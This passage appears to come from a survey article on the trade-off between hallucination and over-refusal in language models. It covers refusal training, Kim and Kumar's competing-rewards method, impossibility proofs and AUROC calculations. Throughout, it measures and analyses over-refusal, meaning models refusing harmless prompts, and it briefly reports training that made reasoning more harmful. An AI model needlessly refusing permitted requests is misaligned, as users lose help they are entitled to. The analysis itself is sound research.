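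Training safety first reduced right answers, as described earlier, and also made the model refuse more harmless prompts than knowledge training alone did, so the second stage did more than erase the first. When knowledge training came first, the model gave 7.7 fewer wrong answers and 5.6 fewer right ones per hundred trivia questions than the original, and it also refused fewer harmless prompts. A shared mechanism would explain why each kind of training also affected the behavior the other targeted.

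*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that making a model more truthful often weakened its safety refusals, because truthfulness and refusal involved some of the same internal components.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to reduce refusals of harmless prompts by changing how models reason about safety. They argue that a safety-trained model's reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision it has already made. When four open models reasoned about harmful prompts, they rarely explored a harmful interpretation, and when they did, their final answers tended to become less safe. A model like this may refuse an ambiguous request without working out whether it is harmful. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't directly show that this kind of reasoning causes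 over-refusal.

On harmful prompts, the training method gives the model a limited reward for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and also rewards it for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for being helpful.

Adding the reasoning and answer rewards for harmful prompts into one total did not work well. If one attempt earns 0.2 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer, and another earns 0 and 0.9, both total 0.9, so training treats them the same despite the difference in reasoning. In the experiment, the answers soon became about as safe as they could get, while the reasoning kept becoming more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful.

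Kim and Kumar next excluded attempts whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The model then stopped exploring harmful possibilities, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually occurred together. Training worked as intended only when they scored the reasoning and the answer separately and applied each score to the part it measured.

They measured safety as the share of attacks the model resisted and compliance as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it did not refuse. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had a combined score of 0.930. Training with a single total reward gave 0.910, and rewarding only the safety of the answer on harmful prompts gave 0.892.

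The combined score is the quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared values, which favours unbalanced results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance scores 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both, and a model that refused everything would still score 0.707. Kim and Kumar report that over-refusal fell without a loss of safety, but the combined score alone can't show this. Both measures are based only on the final answer, so a developer using this method would have to decide whether users should be able to see the reasoning.

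## Whether some trade-off is unavoidable

Better rewards, labels and confidence estimates can reduce both faults at once, but developers may be unable to eliminate both. Several proofs seem to show that a language model must either state falsehoods or withhold truths. Their scope depends on their assumptions, especially about whether the model may abstain and how many questions it must answer.

### Facts that appear only once

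*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model that hasn't seen such a fact cannot work it out, whereas it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison.

The argument uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If one statement is removed at random from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appeared only once. The share of statements whose fact appears once is therefore a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact absent from the training data.

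Suppose this share is 20% for birthdays. Pretraining fits the model's output to the frequencies in real text, so about 20% of the birthdays the model states will not be in its training data. Nearly all of these will be false, because the training data doesn't indicate which date is right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid these errors but be badly calibrated, because it would repeat one-off statements more often than they recur in new text.

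The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and at most one such fact per document, and that no unseen fact is much likelier than the rest. It also leaves out users' questions. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know", which counts as a valid reply. Suppose the training data has N examples, and a share s of them answer a question that no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

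share of false replies ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, with s = 0.2, E = 364 and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the model must give false replies to at least 18% of questions if N is 100 million, but only about 8% if N is a million. The difference comes from the third term, a margin for chance that shrinks as the data grows, so the minimum approaches 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its rate of false replies down to about s, so no proof could set the minimum much higher.

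Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not remove the problem. The model would learn how often the writers did not know the answer, which has little to do with which questions the model can answer correctly.

A broader theorem covers other kinds of error. A language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels an even mix of valid statements and random errors, apart from small corrections. Some causes of mislabelling disappear with a better model. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two has no way to determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". It gets such sentences wrong at least half the time, while a model that uses the whole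 sentence does not have this problem. But even a better model could not supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

A model that is free to abstain can avoid the limit by having a larger δ. If further training taught it to reply "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar birthday, its false replies could fall to zero, and δ would then have to be at least 0.18 in the case with 100 million examples. Even with a δ this large, the model could still be well calibrated in the usual sense, because δ only compares how often the model gives its likelier replies with how often those replies occur in real text.

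Kalai and Vempala present GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training as consistent with their theory. This is weak support because, as they note, the result concerns calibration on a multiple-choice test, which is a different quantity from the calibration in their theory.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They imagine a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong, and a variation makes each of them wrong on infinitely many. The list can include every existing language model at every stage of its training.

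In Xu and colleagues' proof, each question has exactly one correct reply, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination, though they acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The proof also constructs the correct answers to make the listed models fail, so it does not show that a model must fail on questions people actually ask.

A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. For example, a model that was wrong only on questions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, would make 20 errors in the first million questions. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) sums up this middle position.

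In its post, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The accompanying preprint gives a simple counterexample. A system could combine a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a general assistant.

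OpenAI therefore disagrees with Xu and colleagues less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues showed that a model will make errors if it must answer everything, while OpenAI showed that a model can avoid them if it may refuse almost everything. Neither result establishes how much a model can answer without making any errors.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers whether a trade-off is unavoidable for yes-or-no questions in mathematics. In a formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. A classical theorem of logic implies that no program can answer yes to every provable statement, no to every disprovable one and always finish with a reply, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program that always replies and never makes an error must therefore abstain on some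 statements that have a proof or a disproof. It could search for both at once and would eventually find whichever existed, but there is no general method for deciding when to stop the search.

This trade-off between the two faults is real but narrow. In principle, a program can settle every statement in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Even in harder theories, a developer can add any particular missed statement to a list of known answers. The limit applies only to the infinite set of statements as a whole, and Imamura points out that it gives no estimate of how often real systems err.

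### Avoiding errors without leaving things out

Another group of proofs concerns what a model can learn from examples of correct text alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the problem as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a "language", meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a list the player knows. The list may also be infinite. The opponent reveals the valid strings one at a time, and after each one the player must produce a valid string not yet revealed. Nobody tells the player whether its strings are valid. The player wins if it eventually stops making errors.

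Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player has a winning strategy for every such list. This is surprising because, for many lists, the player cannot reliably work out which language the opponent chose. However, the strategy avoids errors by drawing on an ever narrower part of the language. They call this a tension between validity (producing only valid strings) and breadth (covering the full range of them).

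Suppose the valid strings are either all strings or only those of even length, and every string so far has had an even length. A player that produces only even-length strings never produces an invalid string, but it misses every odd-length string if those are valid too. This conflict is temporary, because an odd-length string will eventually appear if any are valid.

The conflict can also be permanent. Suppose the language is either all whole numbers or all whole numbers from some lowest one upwards. If the lowest number seen so far is −5, the player does not know whether −6 is valid. It avoids errors if it stays at −5 or above, but it then excludes infinitely many valid numbers if the language has no lowest one. If −6 later appears, the player still does not know whether −7 is valid, and the same problem recurs with each new lowest number.

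Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is widespread. They required that a model, given enough random examples, be able to produce every remaining valid string and nothing else. No model that writes one token at a time can do this when the correct language cannot be identified from the list of candidate languages. If one could, its outputs would reveal which language it had learned. Allowing the model to omit a finite number of valid strings does not help if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing.

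Examples marked as invalid remove this obstacle. The player in the number game could then assume there was no lowest number until it saw an invalid one. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining may help models in the same way.

### Later results on coverage

Most later work requires only partial coverage. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of the language in a fixed order and measured what share of them the player produces over the whole game. They proved that a player can stop making errors and still produce at least a fixed positive share. In the number game, −6 is risky at first but becomes safe once −7 appears, so a careful player can produce it later.

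*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guaranteed share to one half. Even a player who knew the language could not guarantee a larger share, because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings first.

The conflict returns under stricter measures. A player can produce half of the language overall and still leave large gaps, much as a model might cover most topics well and one hardly at all. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) uses a measure that counts such gaps, and under it the best guarantee for some lists is zero. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, proved that when strings vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no single best player. The player that covers one possible language best may cover another less well, so the designer must choose which to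 favour.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that strong impossibility results return when the player must also produce strings promptly. In the number game, a player that waits for −7 before producing −6 may take too long.

Allowing rare errors can greatly increase how much of a language a player can guarantee to produce. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) considers a game in which an opponent reveals only part of the language. If the examples cover 10% of it, the most a player can guarantee to produce is 5% if it must eventually stop making errors, but 90% if it may keep making them at a rate that falls towards zero.

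However, allowing more errors does not always increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs a collection of languages that is too large to arrange in a list and for which no error rate raises the guaranteed coverage above zero.

On the whole, these refinements weaken the conflict, which remains severe mainly when coverage must be complete, evenly spread or prompt. The game also differs greatly from ordinary question answering. The opponent may reveal examples in the worst possible order, the player has unlimited time, and in the basic version the player is never asked a particular question that it could decline.

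### What a given skill at distinguishing allows

For the models people use, a more immediate limit is how well they can tell questions they can answer from questions they cannot. Suppose a model gives every question a confidence score. For unanswerable questions, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For answerable questions, the curve has the same width but a mean of d. The difference between a random answerable score and a random unanswerable one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

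AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the model answers whenever the score is above a cutoff t, it answers a share 1 − Φ(t) of the unanswerable questions and refuses a share Φ(t − d) of the answerable ones.

Suppose a model's scores for answerable and unanswerable questions are normally distributed with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.81 then means the two averages are 1.24 standard deviations apart. To answer only 10% of the unanswerable questions, the model has to refuse any question that scores less than 1.28 standard deviations above the unanswerable average. That cutoff is slightly above the answerable average, so the model also refuses 52% of the answerable questions. With an AUROC of 0.96, the averages are 2.48 standard deviations apart, and the same cutoff makes the model refuse only 12% of the answerable questions.

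The table gives the share of answerable questions refused for several limits on false answers.

| AUROC | 20% false answers | 10% false answers | 1% false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.81 | 34% | 52% | 86% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.96 | 5% | 12% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 17% |

At any fixed AUROC below 1, reducing false answers increases needless refusals, because the curves for correct and false answers overlap everywhere. A higher AUROC means fewer needless refusals at every limit on false answers.

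Bell curves are a simplification, but predictions based on them can come close to real results. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.81 in ten models that favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The formula predicts that they would refuse 26% of the answerable ones, and the actual average was 29%.

AUROC alone does not determine how many answerable questions a model must refuse to keep false answers rare. Suppose a model identifies 62% of the answerable questions with certainty and cannot distinguish the rest from the unanswerable ones. Its AUROC is 0.81, and to answer at most 10% of the unanswerable questions, it must refuse 34% of the answerable ones. If it instead identifies 62% of the unanswerable questions with certainty and cannot distinguish the rest from the answerable ones, its AUROC is still 0.81, but it must refuse 74% of the answerable questions to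 meet the same limit. A developer who needs a low rate of false answers should therefore measure refusals at that rate.

Knowing more doesn't necessarily make it easier for a model to tell which questions it can answer. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. Some questions will remain unanswerable no matter how capable models become, but these force a trade-off only if the model cannot recognize them.

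### How many refusals an error is worth

None of these calculations determines which limit on false answers to choose. That depends on the error penalty λ. Suppose that half of the questions are answerable and the model gets every answerable question right if it answers. With the same bell curves, the best cutoff is

t = d/2 + (ln λ)/d.

The table gives false answers as a share of the unanswerable questions and refusals as a share of the answerable ones.

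| Error penalty λ | AUROC 0.81: false answers | AUROC 0.81: refusals | AUROC 0.96: false answers | AUROC 0.96: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 60% | 5% | 21% |
| 9 | 1% | 87% | 2% | 36% |

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a student using the model to study and 9 for an engineer using it to check an elevator's load limit. At an AUROC of 0.81, the best model for the student refuses 27% of the answerable questions, and the best model for the engineer refuses 87%. Both users rely on the same confidence scores and neither is mistaken about what the model knows, so the refusal rates differ only because the penalties do.

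A compromise cutoff may suit neither the student nor the engineer. With the cutoff for λ = 3, the student would gain about 16 points per hundred questions instead of 23. The engineer would lose about 10 points instead of gaining 2, and would do better with a model that never answered.

According to OpenAI's preprint, the ideal penalty varies with the problem, the application and the users. If the question does not state a threshold, no model is best for everyone unless it is always right. A model that followed a stated penalty, as in the open rubrics described earlier, could serve both the student and the engineer, but someone would still have to set the penalty.

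Asking users what they prefer may not settle the question either. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an explicit admission that the model did not know. A developer could respect that preference or decide that it harms the people who hold it, and measuring the model's calibration or AUROC would not show which choice is right.
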